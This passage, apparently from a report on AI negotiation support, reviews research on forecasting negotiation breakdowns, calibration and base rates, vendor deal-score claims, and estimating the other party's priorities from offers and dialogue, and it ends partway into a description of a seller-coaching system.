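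*Negotiation Outcome Classification Using Language Features* (2013), an early attempt to predict failure from language, used only 20 transcripts of face-to-face negotiations. One model placed each utterance on a scale from integrative to distributive talk, and a second used those placements to classify the negotiation as successful or unsuccessful. The classification was right 80% of the time at the midpoint, 75% at the three-quarter mark and 85% at the end. That is 16, 15 and 17 correct, so the dip at the three-quarter mark is a difference of one negotiation. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from about 58% to 92%.

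*Breakdown Detection in Negotiation Dialogues* (Yamaguchi and Fujita, 2020) uses thousands of dialogues from DealOrNoDeal and CraigslistBargain to test models on the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the turns. Models trained on complete dialogues gave too many false warnings of breakdown on the partial ones. Yamaguchi and Fujita suspect these models had learned to treat a short dialogue as a failed one, which would be a serious flaw in a live tool because every negotiation is short at the start. Models trained on partial dialogues did better. Once they had more than half of the turns, over 70% of their warnings were right in both corpora, though they generally missed more breakdowns than the models trained on complete dialogues.

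A year later, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave a recurrent network the sequence of dialogue acts, as labeled by their keyword rules, instead of the words themselves. The table compares this network with BERT, which was given the text. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen breakdown than to a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

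| Corpus and share of talks that fail | Input | AUC | Breakdowns caught | Successes wrongly flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DealOrNoDeal, 23.8% | Acts | 0.84 | 61% | 5.6% | 77% |
| DealOrNoDeal, 23.8% | Text | 0.85 | 65% | 5.8% | 78% |
| CraigslistBargain, 18.9% | Acts | 0.90 | 69% | 9.4% | 63% |
| CraigslistBargain, 18.9% | Text | 0.92 | 70% | 8.6% | 65% |
| JobInterview, 4.9% | Acts | 0.90 | 35% | 2.9% | 39% |
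| JobInterview, 4.9% | Text | 0.71 | 20% | 4.9% | 17% |

The order of the acts matters. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave logistic regression only the number of times each act occurred, its AUC was exactly 0.5 in all three corpora. The clear advantage of acts over text in JobInterview is harder to interpret. Each test there contained only about 25 breakdowns, so the share of them that the models caught varied widely between tests. The act labels also recorded when a participant formally submitted or rejected an interim offer, which may have helped the act-based model.

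The crude labels also caused errors. A player in DealOrNoDeal accepted a split, saying it was "not many points for me but i'll agree to that". The rules labelled the turn as disagreement because it contained the word "not", and the model predicted a breakdown. In a CraigslistBargain dialogue about a $12,000 car, the buyer answered the seller's last price with "that's fine, i will go elsewhere with my money", and the seller said "okay". The rules counted two agreements, and the model predicted a deal.

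### Forecasting or reading the ending

In the car dialogue, the buyer announces that the negotiation has failed. The models in the table above were given complete dialogues, including closing lines like that one. Their scores therefore show how well they recognise how a negotiation ended, which is useful for sorting an archive of past negotiations, but not how early they could have warned that one was failing.

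The price forecasts have a similar problem. Chawla and colleagues follow one negotiation over a bicycle listed at $300. The buyer hoped to pay $150, and the buyer and seller agreed on $200.

| Share of dialogue seen | What the latest messages contain | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | A question about the bicycle's age | $225.91 |
| 40% | A question about its condition | $227.37 |
| 60% | The buyer offers $150, the seller asks $225 | $196.70 |
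| 80% | The buyer offers $200, the seller agrees to $200 | $195.58 |
| 100% | A closing remark | $201.71 |

The 60% row shows a real forecast, and a good one. By the 80% row, both sides have named the price, but the model's prediction is slightly further from it than before. Across the whole test set, accuracy rises most steeply between the 60% and 80% marks, and in many of those dialogues the price had probably been stated by then.

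A live tool also can't tell when 60% of a negotiation has passed, because nobody knows how long the talks will last. A fairer test would make the forecast after a fixed number of turns or minutes, leave out dialogues in which the parties have already accepted or walked away, and compare the forecast with that of a simple baseline given the same offers. The rules of the task also affect whether a short dialogue is a sign of failure. Hale and colleagues did not let KODIS participants walk away until they had exchanged eight messages, so no dispute in that corpus could fail after only two.

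Classifying the current state of a conversation is a different task from forecasting its outcome, even if both produce similar-looking scores. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models sell, includes a prompt for classifying a customer's buying intent, from clear commitment to hostility, based on the final state of the conversation. That suits a benchmark that scores finished dialogues, but a high score on this task would not show that a model can predict how an unfinished dialogue will end.

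### How often a warning is right

Suppose an alarm catches 80% of the negotiations that will fail and wrongly flags 20% of those that will succeed. Whether a user should believe a warning depends on the base rate, the share of negotiations that fail in that setting.

Of 1,000 negotiations like those in JobInterview, 49 fail. The alarm catches about 39 of them but also flags about 190 of the 951 successes (20%), so only 17% of its roughly 229 warnings are correct. If 18.9% of negotiations fail, as in CraigslistBargain, 48% of the same alarm's warnings are correct.

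Failure rates vary widely between settings. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI agents bargaining with each other over supply contracts reached agreement 98.9% of the time. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 53% of 164 live disputes ended in a walk-away. The rate ranged from 47% to 58% across disputes mediated by an AI, a person or nobody, but the differences were not statistically significant.

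| Setting | Share that fail | Breakdowns caught per 1,000 talks | False warnings per 1,000 talks | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, supply contracts | 1.1% | 9 | 198 | 4% |
| JobInterview | 4.9% | 39 | 190 | 17% |
| CraigslistBargain | 18.9% | 151 | 162 | 48% |
| Live disputes | 53% | 424 | 94 | 82% |

The alarm tells failures from successes equally well in all four rows. A seller could truthfully advertise the same detection rate in each, even though what users get would range from constant false warnings to a fairly dependable signal.

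Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms but misses more breakdowns. Yamaguchi and Fujita would accept this tradeoff because they think it is worse to tell people that a sound negotiation is failing than to stay silent about a bad one. A lower threshold may be better for a user who can respond to a warning easily, for example by asking whether the other side is still interested.

### Calibration and the Brier score

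The candidate's panel shows a 70% chance of a deal, whereas an alarm gives only a yes or no. The 70% is calibrated if a deal follows about 70% of the times the panel shows that number. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the predictions are ranked. If a model halved every probability it gave, its AUC would stay the same, but a true 70% chance would appear as 35%.

The usual measure that takes the actual numbers into account is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

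Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability of a deal, and oᵢ is 1 if there was a deal and 0 if there wasn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the deal happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

Brier scores also have to be judged against the base rate. A forecaster who gives every JobInterview dialogue a 95.1% chance of success scores 0.047 without reading any of them. In CraigslistBargain, giving every dialogue an 81.1% chance scores 0.153. A Brier score of 0.10 would therefore show skill in CraigslistBargain but would be worse than the constant forecast in JobInterview. The constant forecast is also perfectly calibrated, although it gives no information about any particular negotiation. A useful system has to be calibrated and also give different probabilities to different negotiations.

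A tool can lose its calibration when it is used in a new setting. Suppose a model trained on negotiations of which 18.9% failed estimates that another has a 50% risk of failing. In a setting where only 4.9% fail, the same evidence should give a risk of about 18%, even if failing negotiations look the same in both settings. The correction multiplies the odds of failure by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. But this requires knowing the new base rate, and a person negotiating a single job offer doesn't know it.

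Most published tests don't measure calibration. Yamaguchi and colleagues report AUC, average precision and error rates, none of which would reveal that a model was overconfident. Scores from a prompted language model also need a calibration check. The pipeline in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) has a language model rate a flatmate's messages from 1 to 5 on frustration and confidence in the outcome, among other things. There is no basis for reading a 4 for confidence as an 80% chance of a deal without comparing such ratings with how the talks ended.

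### Tests with newer language models

The most convincing early forecast comes from sales calls. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer studied 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications firm tried to persuade its mobile customers to switch electricity provider. Only 5.5% succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 94.5% of the time. Their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reached an AUC of 0.94 on 2,438 held-out calls, using only the first 60 seconds of each transcript. None of the 60% of calls that the model rated most likely to fail ended in a sale, and salespeople had spent 55 hours on them.

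Sixty seconds is early in a successful call, which lasted ten and a half minutes on average. But failed calls averaged just under three minutes, and some were probably obvious failures within the first minute. When Manzoor and colleagues built software that decides when to hang up, its earliest decisions depended largely on whether the salesperson had reached the right person. That is a much easier question than whether an employer who wants to hire someone will agree to four remote days. The training and test calls also came from the same campaign in the same month.

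The forecast also depends on what the salespeople did next. Some calls failed because the salesperson gave up, and a more persistent colleague might have sold the contract. Manzoor and colleagues compared predicted risk with actual failure by ranking the calls by predicted risk and grouping them into tenths. Their graph shows that calls with a higher predicted risk failed more often, but not whether calls given a 90% risk of failure failed 90% of the time.

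In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Li, Ng and colleagues predicted success in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and can break them. A language model labeled the messages for eight tactics, such as building rapport or discussing moves, and standard classifiers predicted whether a player would gain territory that game year. The classifiers were right about 61% of the time, against 50% for the baseline, with an AUC of about 0.65.

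This result is modest and concerns territory, which a player can gain by breaking an agreement as well as by making one. The classifiers used only counts of tactics, not the content of the promises. Players who wrote more had higher counts for every tactic, so the classifiers' accuracy may partly reflect that active players do better. A system that read the proposals might do much better than 61%.

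Emotion seems to be a stronger signal in disputes than in ordinary deal-making. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to score the emotions in 2,025 KODIS disputes. Those scores explained up to about 40% of the variance in participants' satisfaction, compared with about 5% in earlier work on deal-making. The scores were averaged over the whole dialogue, so they explain satisfaction only after the fact. But anger levels in failed and resolved disputes began to diverge almost immediately after the first round, which suggests that an early warning is possible.

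Rakshit and colleagues also found that 33% of the quarter of disputes with the most self-reported frustration failed, compared with 6% of the quarter with the least. Participants reported their frustration after the dispute, when they already knew whether it had failed. A tool that has to judge frustration halfway through would probably find a less clear difference.

### What sellers of deal scores claim

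Companies already sell such forecasts to sales teams. Gong, whose software records and analyses sales conversations, gives each open deal a likelihood score. According to Gong's *Under the hood of deal likelihood scores*, half of the signals come from conversations and the rest from activity, contacts, timing and history. The system uses the past two years of data and rescores each deal daily. Gong's *FAQs for deal likelihood scores* adds that customers can't tune the model themselves.

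Gong's *About deal likelihood scores* (2026) describes the score as a measure of how likely a deal is to close within its expected period, compared with other deals in the pipeline. The score is therefore at least partly a ranking. A sales manager deciding which customer to call first can use a ranking, but one adding up expected revenue needs calibrated probabilities. Under this definition, a contract signed two weeks late might count as a failure.

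SalesTechStar's *Gong Revolutionizes Revenue Workflows Through New AI-Powered Capabilities* reports Gong's claim that the score can predict "up to 20% more accurately" than customer-database records alone. If the records alone were right 60% of the time, this could mean 72% or 80% accuracy, depending on whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. "Up to" suggests that 20% is the best case.

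Ansarada, which sells software for managing company sales, claims in *Modern Deals Series Part 6* (2021) that its tool can identify the likely winning bidder by day seven "with up to 97% accuracy". The tool uses more than 57 attributes, including logins and time spent viewing documents, so it forecasts from behaviour, not dialogue. The page does not explain how the accuracy was tested or what counts as a correct prediction. If each bidder counts separately, the figure could be almost meaningless. In a sale with 30 bidders, software that predicted that each one would lose would be right about 97% of the time.

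*SalesRLAgent* (Nandakishor, 2025), the paper behind a third product, comes from the company Deepmost Innovations. It reports 96.7% accuracy in predicting sales, against 62% for GPT-4 with examples and 71% and 73% for two unnamed commercial systems. This is limited evidence, because GPT-4o generated the 1.2 million training conversations and their outcomes, and the accuracy comparison doesn't mention any real conversations. If the test conversations were synthetic too, the 96.7% measures how well one model predicts the endings another model wrote. Nandakishor considers it realistic that 44% of the synthetic conversations end in a sale, but only 5.5% of the telecommunications calls did.

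The paper also describes a 90-day trial with 217 sales representatives, in which those who used the tool's guidance closed 43.2% more sales. That figure concerns the guidance and could be true even if the tool's predicted probabilities were very inaccurate.

A company that uses one of these products can check the scores by saving each one on the day it appears, waiting for the deals to close or fail, and comparing each score with the share of deals at that score that closed. It can then calculate a Brier score and compare it with the one it would get by giving every deal the company's average success rate. The company needs the saved scores because the software updates its scores daily, so a deal's final score may already reflect a contract that is about to be signed.

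## Estimating what each party values

Software can forecast a price accurately without knowing the reasons for the employer's demands. But to suggest trading an earlier start for remote days, it has to work out that the employer cares more about the start date than about remote work. Researchers call such an estimate an opponent model, although an accurate one can help both sides.

### Four things to estimate

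Software can estimate the employer's preferences at four levels of detail, which become harder from top to bottom.

| What to estimate | The employer's true value | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of issues | Salary, then start date, then remote days | Stated priorities; which terms the employer gives up first |
| Issue weights | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | Trades between issues that the employer accepts or refuses |
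| Value of each option | July is worth half as much as June | Choices between options on one issue while the others stay fixed |
| Reservation value | 0.45 | Refusals, mentions of other applicants, walking away |

Three issues can be ranked in only six ways, and people often reveal their ranking in ordinary conversation. Weights are harder to estimate because "salary matters most" is true of an employer with a salary weight of 0.4 and of one with a weight of 0.8. Option values add more unknowns, and few negotiators discuss an issue in enough detail to show how much worse July is than June.

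A party's reservation value, the worst deal it would accept, is hard to estimate mainly because people hide it. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) give the usual reason in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, which is that an opponent who knows this value can force that outcome. A refusal is weak evidence of the value, since people also refuse offers they would take later. Researchers have nonetheless recovered buyers' willingness to pay from shopping transcripts.

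For finding trades, a ranking is often enough. Hindriks and Tykhonov cite earlier work showing that negotiators who know only the order of the other side's weights can reach much more efficient deals. Predicting whether the employer will accept a particular deal requires numbers, and their method gets them from the ranking with a simple rule:

wᵢ = 2rᵢ / (n(n + 1))

Here n is the number of issues, and rᵢ runs from 1 for the least important issue to n for the most important. With three issues, the weights are always 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

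Suppose the software has the employer's ranking and reservation value right, and evaluates a deal of $100k, four remote days and a July start. With the true weights, this deal is worth 0.45 to the employer, just enough for them to accept. With the rule's weights, it appears to be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.42, so the software would predict a refusal and rule out the best deal the candidate could get.

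### Inferring priorities from offers

The simplest methods ignore the wording and count which terms a party holds on to. Suppose these are the employer's first five offers.

| Round | Salary | Remote days | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90k | 0 | June |
| 2 | $90k | 0 | June |
| 3 | $90k | 2 | June |
| 4 | $90k | 4 | June |
| 5 | $90k | 4 | July |

The salary never changes, the start date changes once and the remote days change twice. Ranking the issues from fewest changes to most gives the employer's true order of priorities, because this employer first gives up the terms it values least. If the employer had moved on salary early to show goodwill, the count would have been misleading.

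Hindriks and Tykhonov replace the count with Bayesian updating. Their software starts with a list of hypotheses about the opponent, each with a probability, and raises or lowers the probabilities after every offer. Each hypothesis combines a ranking of the issues with a shape of preference for each issue. The opponent may prefer low values, high values or some value in the middle, with the score falling in a straight line on either side of it.

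An offer can only distinguish between hypotheses if the software has some idea of how good the offer was for the party that made it. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that people start with their best deal and then gradually concede. In their version, the expected value of an offer starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 each round. The software then compares this target, u′, with the value u that the offer would have under each hypothesis:

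likelihood ∝ exp(−(u − u′)² / 2σ²)

The closer the two values are, the more support the hypothesis gains. A small σ means the software relies heavily on the assumed pace of concessions.

In round 5, the target is 0.75. For simplicity, this example gives the software the value of σ, 0.2, and the employer's preference for a low salary, few remote days and an early start. All six rankings start equally likely, and the software updates their probabilities using only the fifth offer.

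| Ranking, most important first | Value of the offer under it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, start, remote | 0.67 | 17% | 31% |
| Salary, remote, start | 0.58 | 17% | 24% |
| Start, salary, remote | 0.58 | 17% | 24% |
| Start, remote, salary | 0.42 | 17% | 8% |
| Remote, salary, start | 0.42 | 17% | 8% |
| Remote, start, salary | 0.33 | 17% | 4% |

The true ranking is now the most likely, at 31%. The chance that remote work comes first has fallen from 33% to 12%, which makes sense because the employer has just offered the maximum number of remote days. The offer barely changes the chance that the start date comes first, which goes from 33% to 32%.

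The assumption about concessions can also produce wrong estimates. Suppose the employer offers $90k, four days and June, and repeats that offer every round. The target still falls each round, so from the seventh round on, each repetition fits an employer who cares most about remote work better than it fits the real one, because the offer would be worth only 0.5 to someone with that priority. Hindriks and Tykhonov acknowledge that their assumption is not always realistic, but argue that parties usually have to make some concessions to reach a deal.

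People exchange few offers, which also limits this method. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, write that people may exchange as few as ten offers in a session, while software agents can exchange thousands in less than a minute. They suggest that people may make up for the small number of offers by telling each other what they want.

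### What one remark adds

The same arithmetic works for words. Suppose the employer also uses software, which considers only two hypotheses about the candidate's top priority. It gives remote work and salary a prior probability of 0.5 each. The candidate then writes, "I could move on salary if I keep four remote days."

The software needs to know how likely this remark is under each hypothesis. Say that a candidate who cares most about remote work would make it with probability 0.6, and one who cares most about salary with probability 0.15. Bayes' rule gives:

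P(remote first | remark) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.30 / 0.375 = 0.8

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, which here is four to one. But the likelihoods are hard to estimate, and they can't be read from the dialogue. A candidate who only pretends to care about remote work could make the same remark. If salary-first candidates would make it with probability 0.3 instead of 0.15, the result would be 0.67.

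Software that treats each message as independent evidence will also become overconfident about people who repeat themselves. If the candidate makes the same point again in the next message and the software applies the same ratio, the probability rises to 0.94. But the second remark adds little evidence, since anyone who made the first would probably stand by it.

The remark helps identify the ranking but leaves the other three targets mostly unknown. The weights for remote work and salary could be 0.5 and 0.4, or 0.8 and 0.1. The remark also doesn't show whether two remote days would be nearly as good as four or almost worthless, or how low a salary the candidate would accept.

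### Training a model to rank priorities

Researchers can train a model on dialogues in which they know the speakers' priorities, instead of choosing likelihoods by hand. Zhan and colleagues note that earlier methods usually needed the complete dialogue, by which point it is too late to give advice. The ranking model in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* works on partial dialogues from CaSiNo, the campsite corpus.

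The model first encodes each message with RoBERTa, a language model of the same type as BERT. A second layer combines each message with the ones before it and gives every issue a score between 0 and 1. Sorting the scores gives the ranking. Training penalizes the model unless it scores the more important issue in each pair at least 0.3 higher. If food should rank above water but they score 0.7 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.2, the amount by which the gap falls short.

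Chawla and colleagues had only about 1,500 training examples, counting each dialogue once from each side, so they added data from two other sources. They turned the arguments that CaSiNo players had written before negotiating into short artificial dialogues. They also used dialogues from DealOrNoDeal, renaming its books, hats and balls as food, water and firewood. The table gives the results after five messages from the opponent, which is nearly all the opponent sends in a typical CaSiNo dialogue.

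| Method | Whole ranking correct | Top priority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| Word frequencies | 28.5% | 53.4% |
| RoBERTa, trained on DealOrNoDeal only | 45.2% | 68.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained on CaSiNo dialogues | 60.1% | 82.0% |
| The same, plus both added sources | 63.6% | 82.8% |

The model found the top priority far more often than the word-frequency baseline did, so it clearly learned something from the language. The added sources helped most when CaSiNo data was scarce. The model did about as well with half of the CaSiNo dialogues plus the added sources as it did with all of the CaSiNo dialogues alone. With the full CaSiNo data, the added sources raised the score for the whole ranking by 3.5 points, about as much as the score varied between test rounds.

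Accuracy was lower earlier in the dialogue. The best model averaged 48.7% for ranking all three issues correctly when predictions made after fewer messages were given more weight. Some early errors were unavoidable because the players were still making small talk. The model also made mistakes when people gave up something they wanted out of sympathy for the other player. One of the researchers, acting as a human expert, ranked all three issues correctly in 75% of 100 dialogues, compared with 66% for the model.

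The model's accuracy was 68.8% when the two players had similar priorities and 60.3% when their priorities differed more. Chawla and colleagues expected this, because players who compete for the same goods talk more about what they need. But differing priorities make trades possible, so the model was less accurate in the negotiations where its estimates would be most useful for finding trades.

### Asking a language model

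A general-purpose language model can attempt the same task without any training on negotiations. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) gave several models complete dialogues and asked them to pick the other party's most and least important issues from a list. They compared the answers with those of Flan-T5, a much smaller model they had trained separately for each task.

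| Model | CaSiNo, top issue | CaSiNo, lowest issue | JobInterview, top issue | JobInterview, lowest issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in training | 29% | 33% | 17% | 19% |
| Flan-T5, trained on the task | 72% | 72% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 52% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 69% | no valid score | no valid score |

On CaSiNo, GPT-4 did about as well as the trained model. Kwon and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two on either question.

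The JobInterview results are more worrying because that corpus is closest to the job example. With five issues, guessing would be right 20% of the time, and every model with a valid score was close to that. GPT-4 gave usable answers too rarely for the researchers to report its accuracy. The trained Flan-T5 also did badly, so poor prompts can't fully explain the low scores.

The transcripts may contain too little evidence of what each party values. The weights in JobInterview are random, so a party's top two issues could be almost equally important. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that turns average only six words, and many just name a salary or a city. CaSiNo players, by contrast, had prepared reasons for wanting each good.

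An AI advisor also has to track its own user's priorities, and Kwon and colleagues found that this gets harder as the conversation grows. Before a CaSiNo dialogue began, GPT-4 always identified its own side's most and least important issues from the instructions. Once dialogue was added to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 90% for the most important issue and 75% for the least important. The researchers attribute the drop to the model's focus on recent text. A support system could avoid the problem by storing the weight the user gives each issue, and calculating each deal's value, outside the language model.

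For *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), annotators read 395 of the CaSiNo dialogues round by round and recorded what each conversation had shown so far about each player's priorities. If a player hadn't yet indicated a priority, the correct answer was "not given". The labels therefore reflect what a careful reader could conclude from the dialogue, rather than the ranking the player had received privately.

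The best model, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that reasoned step by step, gave the full correct answer 63% of the time, compared with 91% for people. It was right at every round in only 18% of dialogues, compared with 75% for people. The 63% isn't comparable to Chawla and colleagues' matching result, because a model that answered that it had no evidence would score well here and badly on their test.

Models often named an item when they should have answered "not given". GPT-4 sometimes correctly placed water first and food last, then gave a random answer for the middle position, although only firewood was left. Its score also depended on how the question was worded. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 63% when one prompt asked for the high, medium and low priorities together, 40% when three separate questions asked for them, and 20% when the prompt asked for a ranking.

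Both studies tested models from 2023. Current models would probably do much better at elimination and at following instructions, but they still can't recover a priority that the speaker never expressed.

Some systems also use crude rules to interpret what people do express. *MIND* (2026), which has AI agents negotiate travel plans, prompts the model to rate the other side's priority from 1 to 10 by the strength of the wording. "Must" and "essential" suggest a 9 or 10, and "prefer" and "nice to have" suggest 1 to 4. An employer who calls everything essential would get at least a 9 on every issue, so the ratings wouldn't show which one to trade. A reserved employer might get a 3 on an issue that could make the talks fail.

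### Combining words and offers

The combined method in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* builds on Hindriks and Tykhonov's. Its language model, GPT-4.1, only extracts signals such as "prefers issue A" or "opposes option B2". A formula turns each signal into a likelihood, and Bayes' rule combines this with the likelihood of the offer to produce the final numbers.

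When a party says that an issue is important, the likelihood of that remark under each hypothesis is the issue's weight under that hypothesis. Suppose the candidate says that remote work is important, and the rank-based weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If all rankings were equally likely before the remark, the probability that remote work ranks first rises from 33% to 50%. The update is cautious because people often mention issues that are only their second or third priority.

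Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dispute over a sports park, with six AI agents and five issues. The agents had 24 rounds to find a deal, and only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. Five issues can be ranked in 120 ways, and each ranking can occur with 720 combinations of preference shapes, so the software had to consider 86,400 hypotheses for each opponent.

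The agent for the project's developer estimated how many points each of the other five parties gave to every option. The table shows the mean squared error of these estimates (lower is better) for three methods: offers only, GPT-4.1 guessing the points directly, and the combined method. The first column shows the error from guessing 10 points for every option, calculated from the parties' published scores with equal weight for each option. Someone who knew only that each party's ideal deal is worth 100 points could make this guess by allowing 20 points per issue and taking the halfway value.

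| Party | Guessing 10 every time | Offers only | GPT-4.1 directly | Offers and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 125 | 112 | 167 | 159 |
| Other cities | 262 | 232 | 238 | 217 |
| Labour union | 175 | 155 | 185 | 120 |
| Department of Tourism | 115 | 120 | 96 | 99 |
| Environmental League | 269 | 324 | 129 | 201 |
| Average | 189 | 189 | 163 | 159 |

Using language clearly improved on the offers-only method, but that method did no better on average than guessing 10 for every option. The combined method reduced the average error by about 16%, though it barely beat GPT-4.1's direct guesses and did worse than guessing 10 for the mayor. An average squared error of 159 corresponds to a typical error of about 13 points per option, which is large when many options are worth less than that.

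A Bayesian method can't estimate a party's preferences accurately if none of its hypotheses fits them, which may have happened with the Environmental League. The League cares about only two of the five issues, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If the software used Hindriks and Tykhonov's rule, as the description suggests, its weights for the top two issues were always 0.33 and 0.27. In that case, none of its 86,400 hypotheses could describe the League, and more evidence would not have helped. GPT-4.1 had no such restriction when it guessed directly, and its error for this party was much lower.

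The combined method helped the agents agree somewhat more often. When every agent used it, all six accepted the final deal in 62% of 500 runs, compared with 56% for the offers-only method and 32% for direct guesses. When only the developer's agent used a method, the rates were 46%, 45% and 40%, in the same order.

Because the method relies on sincerity, Konishi and colleagues suggest that a later version could give less weight to speakers whose words don't match their offers. The prompt also requires the language model to extract at least one signal from every agent, so an agent that has revealed nothing still affects the estimate. The annotators in *NegotiationToM* could answer "not given" in that situation. The method doesn't estimate reservation values.

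### What dialogue cannot settle

Even software that interpreted every sentence correctly would leave some questions open, partly because different preferences can lead to the same behaviour. In the five offers above, whenever the employer changes its offer, it takes the step that loses it the least value. An employer with weights of 0.4 for salary, 0.35 for the start date and 0.25 for remote days would make the same changes.

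Suppose the candidate responds to the fourth offer ($90k, four remote days and June) by asking for $100k and giving up all the remote days.

| Employer's weights (salary, start, remote) | Loss from $100k | Gain from no remote days | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | −0.20 | +0.25 | +0.05 |

The first employer would lose from the trade and the second would gain, although they have made identical offers so far. The software could tell them apart only by seeing how each responds to such a trade. An advisor might therefore suggest making the trade, as long as the candidate would be happy if the employer accepted.

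The reservation value is similarly hard to estimate. An employer that stops at $90k may have reached its limit, or may be waiting for the candidate to move first. When issues depend on one another, as company and position do in JobInterview, the importance of the company has no single correct value.

#### Why two people's utilities don't add up

Another problem arises when software uses its estimates to recommend the deal with the highest total value. Utility has no natural zero or unit. Doubling all of the candidate's utilities, or adding three points to each, would not change the candidate's choices. The scale from 0 to 1 is a convention, and the software cannot determine from dialogue whether 0.1 on the candidate's scale matters as much as 0.1 on the employer's.

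The choice of scale can decide which deal looks best overall:

| Deal | Candidate | Employer | Sum | Sum if the candidate's scale is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100k, four days, June | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| $90k, four days, June | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Researchers therefore have to adopt a convention before they can add utilities. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI agents often fail to benefit from knowing the other side's priorities, rescales each agent's utility so that walking away is 0 and the ideal outcome is 1. It then adds the rescaled utilities to measure welfare. This treats the difference between walking away and the ideal outcome as equally important for everyone. That may be reasonable in a simulation, but a candidate who badly needs the job might have much more at stake than a large employer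 with other applicants.

Several useful conclusions don't depend on the scale. The software can identify when both sides would prefer one deal to another, or when a deal is worse for the candidate than the second job offer. It can also compare deals by multiplying the two sides' gains over their outside options, a method from the mathematician John Nash. In the table above, the products are 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 for the first deal and 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 for the second. Doubling the candidate's scale doubles both products, so the first deal still has the larger one. But this calculation needs both reservation values, which are the hardest of the four targets to estimate. People can also disagree about whether the product is a fair way to choose.

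#### Preferences that change or were never real

All the methods above try to estimate a fixed set of preferences, but real negotiators may not have one at the start. The candidate might never have considered how much salary two remote days are worth until the employer asks, so there would be no earlier answer for the software to discover. Preferences can also change with new information. When the candidate learns that the lease runs into July, the start date matters much more.

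Software that accumulates evidence would be slow to detect a change in the candidate's priorities. If the candidate has spent ten messages being relaxed about June, those messages still count against the new priority. Giving older messages less weight would help, but it would also discard useful evidence about candidates whose preferences haven't changed. Researchers can't use corpora with fixed, assigned preferences to test which approach works better.

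Assigned preferences also make accuracy figures difficult to apply to real negotiations. CaSiNo assigns priorities at random, so software that always gave the same answer would be right about a third of the time. Real priorities are probably less evenly spread. Suppose 70% of job candidates care most about salary. Software that always answered "salary" would be right 70% of the time without reading any dialogue, and an accuracy of 83% would be a much smaller achievement than on CaSiNo.

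Mistakes can also waste more value in some negotiations than in others. The point values in CaSiNo are close together, so a player who misjudges which of two goods the neighbour prefers can't waste much, but a candidate who misjudges an employer with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can waste far more. Researchers could learn how well these methods work in practice by privately asking real negotiators for their priorities before and after the talks, and comparing the answers with the software's estimates. KODIS comes closest to this, but its participants chose their priorities for an invented dispute.

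## Why an accurate forecast does not by itself give good advice

Software that can forecast how a negotiation will end can also give advice by predicting the outcome of each move the user could make next and recommending the move with the best predicted outcome. *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard example, a coach for sellers trained on CraigslistBargain dialogues and tested with people.

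### How a coach chooses its advice

The coach goes through four steps each time the seller has to reply.

1. It detects the tactics both sides have used so far, such as proposing a price, offering free delivery or hedging ("I could come down a bit"). Classifiers trained on 200 annotated dialogues find some of these, and word lists and simple rules find the rest.
2. It predicts what a human seller would probably do next. A recurrent network reads the words, the tactics and the type of product, and gives each of 24 tactics a probability. The likely ones form a shortlist.
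3. It estimates how each shortlisted tactic would affect the price. A logistic regression takes the number of times each side has used each tactic and gives the probability of a good result for the seller. The coach adds one to the count for a tactic and keeps that tactic if the probability rises.
4. It turns the chosen tactics into a written instruction, often with an example from a similar point in a past dialogue.

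Zhou and colleagues measure the seller's result by how far the price is above the buyer's private target:

ratio = (sale price − buyer's target) / (listed price − buyer's target)

In one dialogue, the seller lists a truck at $14,500, and the buyer, whose target is $8,700, offers $8,000. The coach tells the seller to reject the offer, propose a new price, justify it from the product description and use the word "would". The seller replies that they would really need $12,000 because the truck is in great condition. They settle on $10,750, a ratio of 0.35. An uncoached seller of the same truck accepts $8,700, a ratio of 0.

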